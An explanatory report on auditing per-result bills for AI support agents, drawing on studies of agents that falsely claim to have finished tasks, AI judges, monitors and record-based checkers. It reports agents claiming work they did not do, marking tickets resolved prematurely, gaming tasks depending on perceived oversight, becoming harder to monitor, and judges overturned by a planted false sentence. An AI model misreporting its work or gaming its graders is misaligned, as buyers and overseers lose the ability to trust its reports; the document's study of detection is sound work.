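Six agents that read web pages as text encountered forged confirmations in 504 runs and failed 70% of those runs. The failure rate ranged from 62% for the best agent to 94% for GPT-5.4-mini. The forgeries can't explain all of these failures, because the same agents failed about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites. The agents were also older models, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

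Forged confirmations were one of 29 types of change, which also included slow pages and decoy records. Across all 29, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. An agent can declare a run finished while admitting that it didn't succeed, so these are not all false claims of success. But a vendor that bills for every run declared finished would still charge for them.

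The changes affected people less than they affected the agents. On a subset of 140 tasks, the share that human participants completed on their first attempt fell from 76% to 66%, while the six agents' pass rates over the full set fell by 18 to 28 percentage points.

A support vendor could prevent forged confirmations by having its agent reload the order and check whether its status has changed before reporting success. This would require one more call to the shop's system.

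### What users notice

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents. They found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected. About 10% of these concerned an agent reporting actions it never took, while 15% concerned an agent that ran on without making progress.

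Those shares show what people post about, which was a poor guide to what they had experienced. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents and found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many participants recognised it from their own use. Only half could describe a specific failure before reading an example.

Survey participants also generally expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they rated false reports of actions as both serious and hard to catch. These ratings are opinions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure. Still, a buyer who waits for complaints will probably undercount false reports, because a shop's customer sees only the chat window, while the participants were experienced users who could often inspect the agent's work.

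### Why would an agent claim work it hasn't done?

Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed an explanation in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. When work is hard to check, the grader may reward an attempt that looks finished. The agent then learns to skip the parts where a failure would be obvious and to say nothing about them. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking".

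A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the grader awards 0.6 points to an agent that admits it did only part of the job and 1 point to a report of complete success, unless it notices the omission, in which case it awards nothing. If it notices with probability $q$, a false report of success earns $1-q$ on average. Training then favours the false report whenever

$$1-q > 0.6$$

that is, whenever the grader catches fewer than 40% of omissions. A vendor that bills for unchecked results faces much the same arithmetic, with dollars in place of points.

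Greenblatt's evidence is his own extensive use of two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on unusually hard tasks. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers, the script returned errors, and the agent reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt asked about it, the agent acknowledged that the script had failed. More generally, he found that asking an agent whether it had completed the full instructions usually produced an honest "no". So the agent often has the information but leaves it out of its report.

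He also had his software block an agent from stopping until it printed a set sentence declaring that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes printed the sentence when it wasn't true.

This account is plausible, but Greenblatt did not test the cause, and he acknowledges that he often couldn't tell a misplaced drive from a lack of ability. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming it, and the difference would have appeared only on harder jobs. Cost may also matter. Nolan quotes Aditya Singhal, an Amazon scientist, as saying that developers train models to be concise to save money, and that models pushed too far in that direction quietly do less than users asked. A support vendor paid per result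 has a similar motive to economise.

The best support for Greenblatt's explanation comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. That may have helped, but the GPT-5.6 models, which came out after this change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

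Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, at least on tasks about as hard relative to the agents' abilities as those he was giving them. He expected it to last longer on work that even experts find hard to judge. It is easier to check whether a parcel arrived, so a support vendor has less excuse than most for training its agent on whether its work looks successful.

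### What the developers report

The large AI companies now accept that AI agents sometimes report work they did not do. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks. With each major model, the companies also publish a "system card" that describes their safety tests. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scores "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on helper agents' claims to users without verifying them.

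Newer models may make fewer false claims of completed work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so the rate of false completion claims could have fallen by more or less than half. OpenAI also says that Astra's "monitorability" has decreased, which roughly means that its bad behaviour is harder for a monitor to recognise. The company has added automated monitoring wherever outside customers use Astra with tools.

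Anthropic describes its Mythos 5.1 model as "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. In some circumstances, it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false when they appear in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model before any customer writes. The vendor of a support agent usually controls much of this prompt, and it also bills for the agent's work.

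### Does payment per result make agents less truthful?

None of these studies directly measured how often AI agents report work they did not do when they are paid per result. Smyth, Yang, Yin and their colleagues studied coding, file review and web tasks, and did not pay the agents or their suppliers per result. Advani's study of false success included simulated customer service, but also without payment per result.

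The rates could well be lower in customer support. A refund takes a few steps, whereas the OverclaimBench jobs involved many files, and Greenblatt found the worst behaviour on large, hard tasks. But the kettle's owner can't check her refund until her bank statement arrives, while a developer can open the files and run the program. Either way, applying the 37% or the 80% to a support bill would be a mistake.

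Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user's account of an agent that was measured on how quickly it resolved customer support tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Nobody has verified the story, and the agent's target was speed, with no money involved. But a support vendor that adjusts its agent to raise the number of billable results would be using a very similar target.

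Experiments with other rewards suggest that agents respond to how people score them. *Why do models task game* (2026) examines cases in which a model satisfies the letter of a task without doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether it would get points for partial success. Contracts vary in the same ways. Fin's fee for some handovers is a form of partial credit. An audit is a form of oversight, and a vendor could choose whether to mention it in its agent's instructions.

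A vendor could test fairly cheaply whether payment terms affect what its own agent reports. It would run the same refund requests under two sets of instructions, one saying the company earns 99 cents per resolution and the other saying it earns a flat fee, and check each claimed refund against the payment database. This would measure only the effect of telling the agent about the fee. To measure the effect of its own choices, such as which version of the agent to release after seeing the billable count, the vendor would need to separately compare customers on per-result and flat-fee contracts.

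## Can another AI model check the claim?

An AI model can check a claimed result fairly well if it can look at the shop's records, but poorly if it can only read the conversation. The difference affects bills, because Zendesk and Atlassian both let a language model decide whether a conversation is billable. Researchers call a language model in this role an AI judge.

### False success in simulated customer service

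In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. After each run, the benchmark checks whether the final state of the system matches the one the task required. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and failed 1,730 of the runs.

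Advani sorted these failures by the agent's last message. A failed run counted as a false success if the agent claimed success in that message ("successfully", "all set") and did not admit failure, for example by saying "I cannot" or offering to transfer the customer. A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes as a share of failures | False share of a bill for all true and false successes |
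|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The last column, calculated from Advani's counts, shows what would happen if a vendor charged for every run in which the agent succeeded or falsely claimed success, and for nothing else.

The rate of false successes may have been low in the telecom tasks because the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Someone whose phone still has no signal will say so, while someone waiting for a card refund can't yet tell if it worked. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain of its type and had just 15 false successes. The rate also varied widely between models, with false successes making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason about why an action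 should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where agents write code to do tasks in simulated shopping, payment and music apps. The agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. They recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani also excluded two agent designs that never record a failure and all runs that recorded nothing, so 75.8% isn't a general rate.

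### Judges that read the conversation

Advani then asked five AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) whether the customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Each judge answered yes or no and gave its confidence, which Advani converted into a suspicion score $S$.

The usual measure of such scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick one false success and one true success at random. Then

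$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{false}} > S_{\text{true}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{false}} = S_{\text{true}})$$

A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks the false success as more suspicious scores 1. A score below 0.5 means the judge tends to rank the real success as more suspicious.

No judge scored above 0.65. Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's last message. Checklists, step-by-step instructions and the benchmark's own list of the actions the agent should have taken didn't help much. Sonnet scored 0.63 with that list.

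The judges seem to have relied on confident language. Among runs that had all failed, they gave those that ended with a claim of success completeness scores 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those that ended with an admission of failure. A false statement such as "your refund has been processed" can therefore persuade a judge that the agent completed the task.

On AppWorld, where there is no closing message, the best judge scored 0.54. Advani attributes this to judges taking long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of success. The score is hard to interpret because Advani compared false successes with honest failures. Every task in the test had failed, so a perfect judge would have given them all the same verdict and scored 0.5.

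A much simpler program was better than AI judges at detecting false successes in customer service runs. It counts words and pairs of words, and learns from labelled runs which ones go with false success. On tasks it had not seen in training, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of its flags were false alarms. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds.

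This program is useful for choosing which conversations a person should read, but it doesn't transfer well between domains. Its score fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. A simpler variant started at 0.69 and rose to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, so a shop would have to label some of its own conversations first. The AppWorld version scored 0.95, but it too separated false successes from honest failures, and a vendor paid per result wouldn't bill for honest failures anyway.

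### Do newer judges do better?

Advani's judges are old by late-2026 standards. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested newer ones on about 3,700 conversations from the same benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the main judge. The judge scored 0.73 when given the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal. Of the conversations it accepted in that setup, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. It scored 0.49 when it rated only how satisfying the conversation felt.

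People did no better when they rated satisfaction. In a sample of 150 conversations, three human raters were satisfied with 40, and 57.5% of those had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. This is a concern for vendors that bill when a customer says "thanks", although the raters were reading other people's conversations and had no stake in the outcome.

The 0.73 does not directly replicate Advani's result, because Bodhwani and colleagues asked the judge to separate successes from failures of every type, including those the agent admitted, which are easier to spot. The score for false successes alone could well be lower.

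*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) covers still newer models as judges on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of failed conversations and rejected 19% of successful ones, so a buyer using it as the judge would pay for most failures. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of the failures but rejected 79% of the successes, which would deprive the vendor of most of its income. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 28% of the failures and rejected 25% of the successes. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 34% and 42%.

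A more capable judge still can't find information that isn't in the text. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a small Mistral model as a judge of τ-bench runs. It called 99% of them failures, and its confidence scores ranked the runs no better than chance. They point out that success in this benchmark depends on the final state of the database, and that a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one.

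### Watching how the agent works

Another option is to monitor the agent's behaviour and ignore its claims. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent built on the model qwen3.7-plus, which attempted 361 tasks on a desktop computer and completed 290. In 64 of the 71 failures it ended by claiming success, and it never used its command for declaring failure, although a preliminary check refused 20 impossible tasks before the agent started. A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 113 of the same tasks and declared failure 142 times.

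Two agents are too few to show that more capable agents are less candid, especially since these two ran on different software. But a buyer shouldn't be reassured when an agent never reports a failure. The stronger agent's success claims were right 81% of the time and the weaker one's 45%.

The monitor gives each step a score $S_t$ based on signs of trouble, such as long outputs, unexpected changes on the screen and phrases like "going in circles". It then keeps a running total:

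$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

The alarm goes off when $W_t$ passes a threshold, which was about 17 in the main test. If every step scored 2.5, $W_t$ would rise by 2 each time and trigger the alarm at the ninth step. The effect of a few odd steps in an otherwise normal run would fade.

The monitor caught 42% of failures and raised a false alarm on 6.6% of successful runs. Half of the alarms on failed runs came at least 31 steps before the end, early enough for someone to intervene. The monitor caught none of the failures in the media-player and document tasks, where the agent typically finished quickly and confidently with a wrong result. A failed refund probably looks similar, so this method suits long jobs better than support requests. Kumar and colleagues also warn that an agent trained against the monitor could learn to avoid the signs that trigger it.

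### Checkers that compare claims with records

The best results come from checkers that inspect what the agent changed. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built one called Sauron, which works in three steps:

1. One model searches the final state and the activity record, then proposes a specific claim and the place where the evidence for it is.
2. A separate checker retrieves the evidence from that place. It compares exact values mechanically, asks another model about claims that need interpretation, and rejects any claim whose evidence it can't find.
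3. The system accepts a verdict only if the surviving claims support it, and saves a receipt of the evidence.

In one example, an agent saved a report that put a month's Amazon spending at $1,147, although the account data it had retrieved came to $1,832.48. A judge that read only the agent's reply, "Done—report updated", could not have detected the discrepancy.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant jobs for which people had judged 2,586 requirements. Its F1 score for finding unmet requirements was 0.96 with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.65 for a judge that read only the agent's response. In a second test with planted faults, Sauron caught 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of clean runs. Other judges did worse on this test even with the full activity record, so Sauron's advantage did not come only from access to evidence.

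The checker in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's completion message as "asserted" evidence and a file or database entry read after the run as "attested" evidence. Only attested evidence can establish that the agent met a requirement, a rule that would suit a billing contract. Across three sets of computer tasks, the checker accepted 5% to 14% of failed runs, compared with 15% to 28% for an ordinary judge, and it rejected about 80% of false completion reports. It gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, so a contract would have to state who pays for those.

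A strict checker can reduce a vendor's income by rejecting successful work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that searches an agent's screenshots for evidence on each requirement. It accepted 1% of failed runs in one dataset and 8% in another, while older judges accepted between 22% and 60%. When the older judges used the same newer model as the checker, they accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The new checker itself rejected nearly a third of true successes, so a vendor paid on its verdicts would have to charge almost 50% more per result to make up for the lost income.

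Most of these errors are avoidable for a refund, because a program can look up whether it was made. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checkers for agent tasks, has a rule that if comparing states can show whether a requirement was met, dialogue can't overturn the result. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) applies the same principle to online shopping and uses a judge only for questions that can't be answered from the store's records. For the cracked kettle, a judge would be useful only for questions such as whether the agent explained the returns policy properly.

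A judge with access to records can still be swayed by suggestion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to inspect the agent's work, then added one false sentence attributing the opposite verdict to an expert. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. When the two Claude judges were misled, they had usually investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the "expert". In most datasets, a false report of failure was more effective than a false report of success. Still, whoever writes the judge's instructions can change how many results it counts as successful, and a vendor that runs its own judge normally writes them.

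### What the judge's mistakes do to the bill

Suppose a vendor's agent produces 10,000 candidate results in a month and 20% are false, about the same as the share of false success claims from Kumar's stronger agent. The judge passes 95% of the true results and 40% of the false ones. The share billed is

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.84$$

The vendor bills for 8,400 results, of which 800, or 9.5%, are false. The judge has halved the false share, but at $1 per result the shop still pays $800 for false results. The vendor also isn't paid for 400 results it did deliver.

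The shop can correct for these errors if it knows how often the judge makes them. Let $a$ be the share of candidates the judge passes, $s$ its pass rate for true results and $f$ its pass rate for false ones. The true share is then

$$t = \frac{a-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.84-0.40}{0.95-0.40} = 0.80$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here, people would estimate $s$ and $f$ by checking a sample of candidates against the payment records. The sample has to include results the judge rejected, which don't appear on an invoice. Zendesk's customers could do this because they can open those conversations too.

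The correction can require more human checking than estimating $t$ without the judge. If people check 100 true and 100 false results to estimate the two rates, the estimate of $t$ has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Checking 200 candidates at random and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 5.5 points. Measuring the judge's error rates is therefore worthwhile mainly if the shop can reuse them for several months.

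The judge's error rates can change whenever the vendor updates its agent. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, three of the four judges accepted a Claude agent's failures 17 to 23 percentage points more often than those of the weaker GPT-4o on the same tasks. Suppose an update makes the agent's failures more convincing, so the judge passes 60% of false results instead of 40%. The agent succeeds no more often than before, but the number of billed results rises to 8,800, and the share that are false rises to 13.6%. If the shop keeps using the old error rates, the formula gives a success rate of 87%, so the agent appears to have improved.

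### Choosing the judge

A vendor can also change the count by changing the judge. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the persistent errors of GPT-based judges were 30 wrong rejections and 18 wrong acceptances, while those of Qwen-based judges were 7 wrong rejections and 71 wrong acceptances. Switching from a GPT-based judge to a Qwen-based one could raise a bill substantially without any change to the agent.

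Judges also seem to favour agents built on related models. Bodhwani and colleagues found that the advantage Opus 4.8 gave Claude agents was 0.75 points larger than the one GPT-5.5 gave them, on a seven-point scale. In simulated complaint handling, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that all four judges favoured their own model family, though GPT-5's preference was much weaker than the others'. Hiding the models' names is unlikely to solve this. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%.

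*PADMÉ* (2026), however, found no systematic self-preference among judges of agents' work, and attributed the differences in accuracy mainly to how hard the runs were to judge. A judge may also rate work from its own model family higher because that work is better. But using a judge from another developer costs little, and measuring the judge's errors against payment records would reveal a bias whatever its cause.

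Even an excellent AI check can cost too much for a $1 support request. Grading the 100 personal-assistant jobs with Sauron cost about $298, or $3 each. At that price, checking every candidate would cost far more than it saved, even if Sauron performed as well as it did on the planted faults and cut false charges from $800 to about $60. Support requests are shorter, though, and should be cheaper to check.

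A $3 check makes much more sense for a large coding job or a $900 Medicare refusal, where someone has to interpret the records. The buyer should insist that the checker can read those records directly, and that people remeasure the checker's error rates after each major update to the agent. The checker should also keep its evidence, as *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) proposes, so that either side can replay and challenge a decision. The company running the checker should earn the same fee whether a result passes or fails. A vendor that runs its own checker earns more when the checker is lenient, so it has little reason to look for false results that pass.

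## What can a buyer check with its own records and samples?

A shop that pays for AI support can check most of its bill itself if it has a list of the cases it was charged for. A program can compare every claimed refund with the shop's payment records. Many results, such as an answer about how to descale a kettle, leave no such record, but checking a sample of a few hundred cases is enough to estimate how many of those charges are false. Each check misses something, so the shop needs more than one, and running the less expensive checks first leaves less work for the others.

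### Getting the list

Zendesk's dashboard lists each resolution with its ticket number, tier, channel and time, and links to the ticket and the conversation. Zendesk started the list on March 4, 2026 and keeps the data for up to two years. Buyers can download it for any range of dates, though the download link expires after 14 days, according to Zendesk's *Announcing new export and filtering options for the Resolution dashboards* (2026). A separate daily file, described in Zendesk's *Using the AI Agents Data Export API*, contains the transcripts and goes back to January 2024.

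The list shows "N/A" instead of a ticket number when no ticket exists, which can happen if the shop hasn't turned on tickets for AI conversations. A report built from the shop's own tickets won't fill this gap because, according to Zendesk, it leaves out resolutions on messaging channels. The dashboards also show spending by tier rather than by ticket, so the shop has to work out the price of each line itself.

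The shop should save each daily file when it's created. Zendesk doesn't change a file after creating it, so a saved copy shows how a conversation was originally classified, even if Zendesk relabels it later, as it did with old conversations in May.

Fin's buyers can also copy data about AI conversations into their own databases, as Intercom's *Create an AI Agent report* explains. But *Outcome-Based Pricing Models* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Mark Smith as saying that most software products can't yet break down results in a way that "ties cleanly back to the agreed terms". A buyer should ask for a sample export before signing.

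Small differences between the list and the invoice may only reflect different ways of dating conversations. Fin bills for conversations that start in the billing period, while Zendesk's daily files contain those that ended on a given day. If a vendor bills by start date and exports by end date, a chat that runs past midnight on the last day of the month is billed in that month but appears in the next month's data.

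### Matching results to the system of record

Suppose a shop's list for one month has 20,600 lines at $0.99 each, and its contract, unlike the vendors' published terms, counts a refund only if the money moved and an answer only if it dealt with the customer's problem.

The shop first removes 100 duplicates, then selects the 7,000 results in which the agent said it had changed something. A program checks each order for the change, in the right amount and dated after the customer wrote. For refunds, it waits about two weeks in case the bank sends the money back. If 500 of the 7,000 have no matching change, the shop can reclaim 600 charges, including the duplicates, or $594, with evidence for each one. That leaves 20,000 results on the bill.

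| Claimed result | Record to check | What the match misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refund issued | The payment company's settlement record | A refund that the shop's policy didn't allow |
| Order changed | The warehouse's packing record | A change the customer didn't ask for |
| Password reset | The customer's next successful login | A customer who didn't try again |
| Ticket closed | Whether the ticket reopened | A customer who opened a new ticket instead |

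The best evidence is a record that the agent can't write to. Many support agents can mark a ticket as solved or add a note to an order. A "solved" status then proves only that the agent set it.

The match also needs an identifier that appears in both sets of records. Zendesk's list has a ticket number but no order number. Zendesk's daily file has a field for details that the agent collected during the conversation, and Zendesk's example of that field describes a holiday booking. A shop should be able to have its agent store the order number there.

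Matching can't help with the other 13,500 results on the list, in which the agent only gave information.

### Customers who come back another way

A customer with a cracked kettle might use the chat window, send an email a few days later and telephone the following week. If an AI agent handles the chat and the email, the shop can pay twice for a problem that its staff finally solve by phone. According to AppDirect's product listing *Zendesk Automated Resolutions*, Zendesk counts usage per conversation and treats one person's visits over several channels as separate. Fin's deduction for a returning customer applies only when the customer returns to the same conversation.

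To find these cases, the shop groups its contacts by person, using email addresses, phone numbers, account names and order numbers. It then looks for anyone who contacted it again after a billed result. According to Mitchell, many contact centres treat a case as resolved only if the customer doesn't call back within 30 days, while the vendors he compares wait 72 hours at most. The shop should use the longer period, so it has to wait a month before running this check.

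Some people come back about a different problem, so the shop has to read some of these contacts. Suppose 2,400 of the 20,000 results were followed by another contact within 30 days. Staff read 100 of those later contacts, chosen at random, and find that 50 concern the same problem as before. That suggests about 1,200 repeats (give or take 240), or 6% of the bill.

The shop's right to a refund depends on the contract. If the contract doesn't count customers who return through another channel, these charges are valid, but the shop can use the 6% to argue for a longer window at renewal. The check also misses customers who gave up or wrote again from a different address.

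### Asking the customers

When an answer leaves no record, often only the customer can confirm the result. The shop can write to a random sample of customers and preferably ask a factual question. "Did the $40 reach your account?" is better than "How satisfied were you?", since a customer may be pleased with a polite promise that the agent didn't keep. The shop should ask about a refund after the money is due.

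The difficulty is that most people won't reply. If a share $r$ of customers reply, and the problem remains unsolved for a share $e_r$ of those who reply and $e_n$ of those who don't, the overall rate is

$$e = r\,e_r + (1-r)\,e_n$$

Suppose the shop writes to 1,000 customers and 300 reply, of whom 45 (15%) say the problem remains. The true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 4.5%, if everyone who ignored the message was fine, to 74.5%, if none of them were. Sending the survey to more people won't narrow that range, because the same kinds of people will ignore it.

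What does help is to pursue a few of the silent ones properly. The shop picks 100 of the 700 at random and telephones them, several times if necessary, perhaps with a $5 voucher. If it reaches them all and eight still have the problem, then $e_n$ is about 8% and the overall rate is

$$0.3 \times 0.15 + 0.7 \times 0.08 = 10.1\%$$

Here the people who replied were unhappier than the rest, so 15% was too high. They could just as easily have been happier, which would have made the figure too low. If 20 of the 100 never answer the phone, the shop still knows nothing about the 14% of the sample they represent.

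A buyer that relies on the vendor's own survey should find out who received it. If the agent offers the survey mostly after conversations that went well, the results won't represent all customers, even with a high response rate. Zendesk's daily file uses different codes for customers who ignored the survey and customers who never got it.

### Test cases with a known answer

Retailers sometimes hire mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers and report on the service. A buyer can do the same to an AI agent. Staff place real orders, contact the agent with a problem whose correct result they already know, and later look for the case on the bill. These tests would suit Fin's published terms:

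| Test case | What the agent should do | Correct charge |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged item qualifies for a refund, and the customer says thanks | Refund it | $0.99 |
| The order is too old for a refund, and the customer accepts this | Refuse and explain why | $0.99 |
| The shop has locked the order, so the refund procedure fails | Admit the failure and hand over | None |
| The customer asks for a person after getting an answer | Hand over | None |
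| The customer ignores a clarifying question | Nothing more | None |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Help again or hand over | At most one in total |

The locked order is probably the most useful test, because the agent's action fails and the customer can't yet see that it failed. Agents are least reliable in this situation, and their claims are most tempting to believe. If the agent writes "refunded" and the case appears on the bill, the shop has found both a false report of success and a false charge. The refund refusal tests for the opposite error, in which the agent grants a refund it should refuse in order to end the conversation pleasantly.

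Testers should use the public chat window and ordinary accounts. Zendesk's data marks conversations run in test mode, so a vendor could easily treat those differently. Testers should also vary the names and wording they use, or the agent's developers may learn to recognise the tests.

Fifty tests cost the shop at most about $50 in charges, plus staff time. They have a 92% chance of catching at least one error if the agent mishandles 5% of such cases, but only about a 40% chance if it mishandles 1%. Because the shop chose the mix of tests, their failure rate can't be used to estimate how much of the real bill is wrong. The shop needs a random sample of real cases for that.

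### Reviewing a sample blind

For the last check, people read a random sample of billed cases and decide whether each one meets the contract's definition. They have the transcript, the shop's records and anything the earlier checks found, but they shouldn't see the vendor's verdict. In Zendesk's daily file, that means hiding the tier, the resolution status and a field in which Zendesk's software gives its reasons, because a tired reviewer who reads those reasons first will probably agree with them. The example in Zendesk's documentation is "The AI agent provided the requested information."

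The agent's claims are part of the conversation, so the reviewers can't avoid them entirely. It makes sense to read the customer's request and the records first, write down what should have happened, and only then read the agent's replies. Two people should judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The shop can also include test cases it knows are failures, to see how many the reviewers miss.

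The vendor should get a chance to respond before anyone calculates a refund. For the *Medicare Hospital Provider Compliance Audit* of Sarasota Memorial Hospital, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had independent medical reviewers examine 100 of the hospital's claims. After the hospital commented on the draft report and sent more documents, the auditors withdrew four of their error findings and changed the amounts of two others. The final report found 26 wrong claims, and the hospital still disputed most of those findings.

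A buyer also needs a rule for missing evidence. CMS tells its auditors to treat a claim as overpaid if the hospital or doctor doesn't provide the records. A shop could do the same when a vendor doesn't provide transcripts that only the vendor holds. The rule would be unfair if a ticket is missing because the shop never turned tickets on.

### Why the vendor must not choose or foresee the sample

A sample can represent the whole bill only if every line had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Neither 400 "representative" transcripts offered by a vendor nor a buyer's review of only the cases customers complained about meets this condition.

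Letting the vendor learn in advance which results will be checked is as harmful as letting it choose them. Suppose 12% of the 20,000 results are false, and the vendor learns which 400 the shop will check. About 48 of those would be false, and the vendor could correct them before the check by issuing the missing refunds or sending those customers a better answer. The shop would then find no false results in its sample, even though about 2,350 of the other results it was billed for would still be false.

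To prevent this, the shop first saves the full list so that neither side can add or remove lines. It then takes a starting number, or seed, from something nobody could have predicted, such as that evening's public lottery draw, and runs a program that uses the seed to pick the sample. The shop copies the evidence for those cases before telling the vendor which ones they are. It then hands over the seed and the program so the vendor can rerun the selection. CMS requires its auditors to record the seed for the same purpose.

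Medicare's auditors usually warn a doctor or hospital that a review is coming and list the claims under review. The warning is less of a problem here because the auditors draw from claims that Medicare has already paid, for treatment that is already over.

### From 48 failures to a refund

Suppose the shop draws 400 of the remaining 20,000 results and 48 fail. The estimated error rate $\hat e$ is 48/400, or 12%. Another random 400 would have given a slightly different number, and the usual measure of that uncertainty is

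$$\hat e \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat e\,(1-\hat e)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the sample and $z$ depends on how sure the shop wants to be. The square root comes to 1.62 percentage points. For a 95% interval $z$ is 1.96, which gives a range from 8.8% to 15.2%.

At 12%, the false charges would total 2,400 × $0.99, or $2,376. Medicare's method gives a smaller refund because it uses the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval, which should be below the true rate nine times out of ten. With $z$ = 1.28, that limit is 9.9%, so the refund is about $1,960.

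CMS gives reasons for demanding only the lower limit. A demand for the middle estimate would be too high about half the time, and a hospital could reasonably object that the auditor's sample was too small to justify it. The lower limit gives the hospital the benefit of the doubt. A small sample widens the range and lowers the demand, so the auditor bears the loss from the imprecision. CMS can therefore recover money without the very large samples that a precise figure would need.

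The rule applies "in most situations", but auditors may demand the middle estimate if it is very precise and they have sound statistical reasons. The current wording dates from April 2023. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4, Chapter 8, and Exhibits in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023), issued that July, revised other parts of the chapter but not this one.

Fallon Health Weinberg, a health plan, uses the same one-sided limit, and Iowa Medicaid uses a similar method. Iowa's *Extrapolating Error Rate from Statistical Sampling to Larger Populations* (2023) gives an example in which $4,460 of a $29,750 sample, or 15%, was wrong. Iowa subtracts a margin of 4.18 percentage points and applies the remaining 10.82% to payments of $1.7 million, for a refund of about $184,000. The inspector general is more cautious than CMS and uses a limit meant to fall below the true figure 95% of the time. With that limit,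 the shop's refund would be about $1,850.

Using the lower limit lets the vendor in the example keep about $410 of the $2,376 on average, so the contract also needs a penalty to make overcounting unprofitable. The lower limit also makes each disputed case worth contesting, because the refund drops by about $46 if the vendor gets one of the 48 failures overturned.

### Checking some kinds of result more than others

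A shop can often guess which results are more likely to be wrong. Suppose that of its 20,000 results, 12,000 ended with the customer going silent and 8,000 with the customer confirming that the problem was solved. The shop can use stratified sampling, which means drawing a separate random sample from each group. It checks 300 of the silent cases and finds 57 failures (19%), then checks 100 of the confirmed ones and finds one (1%).

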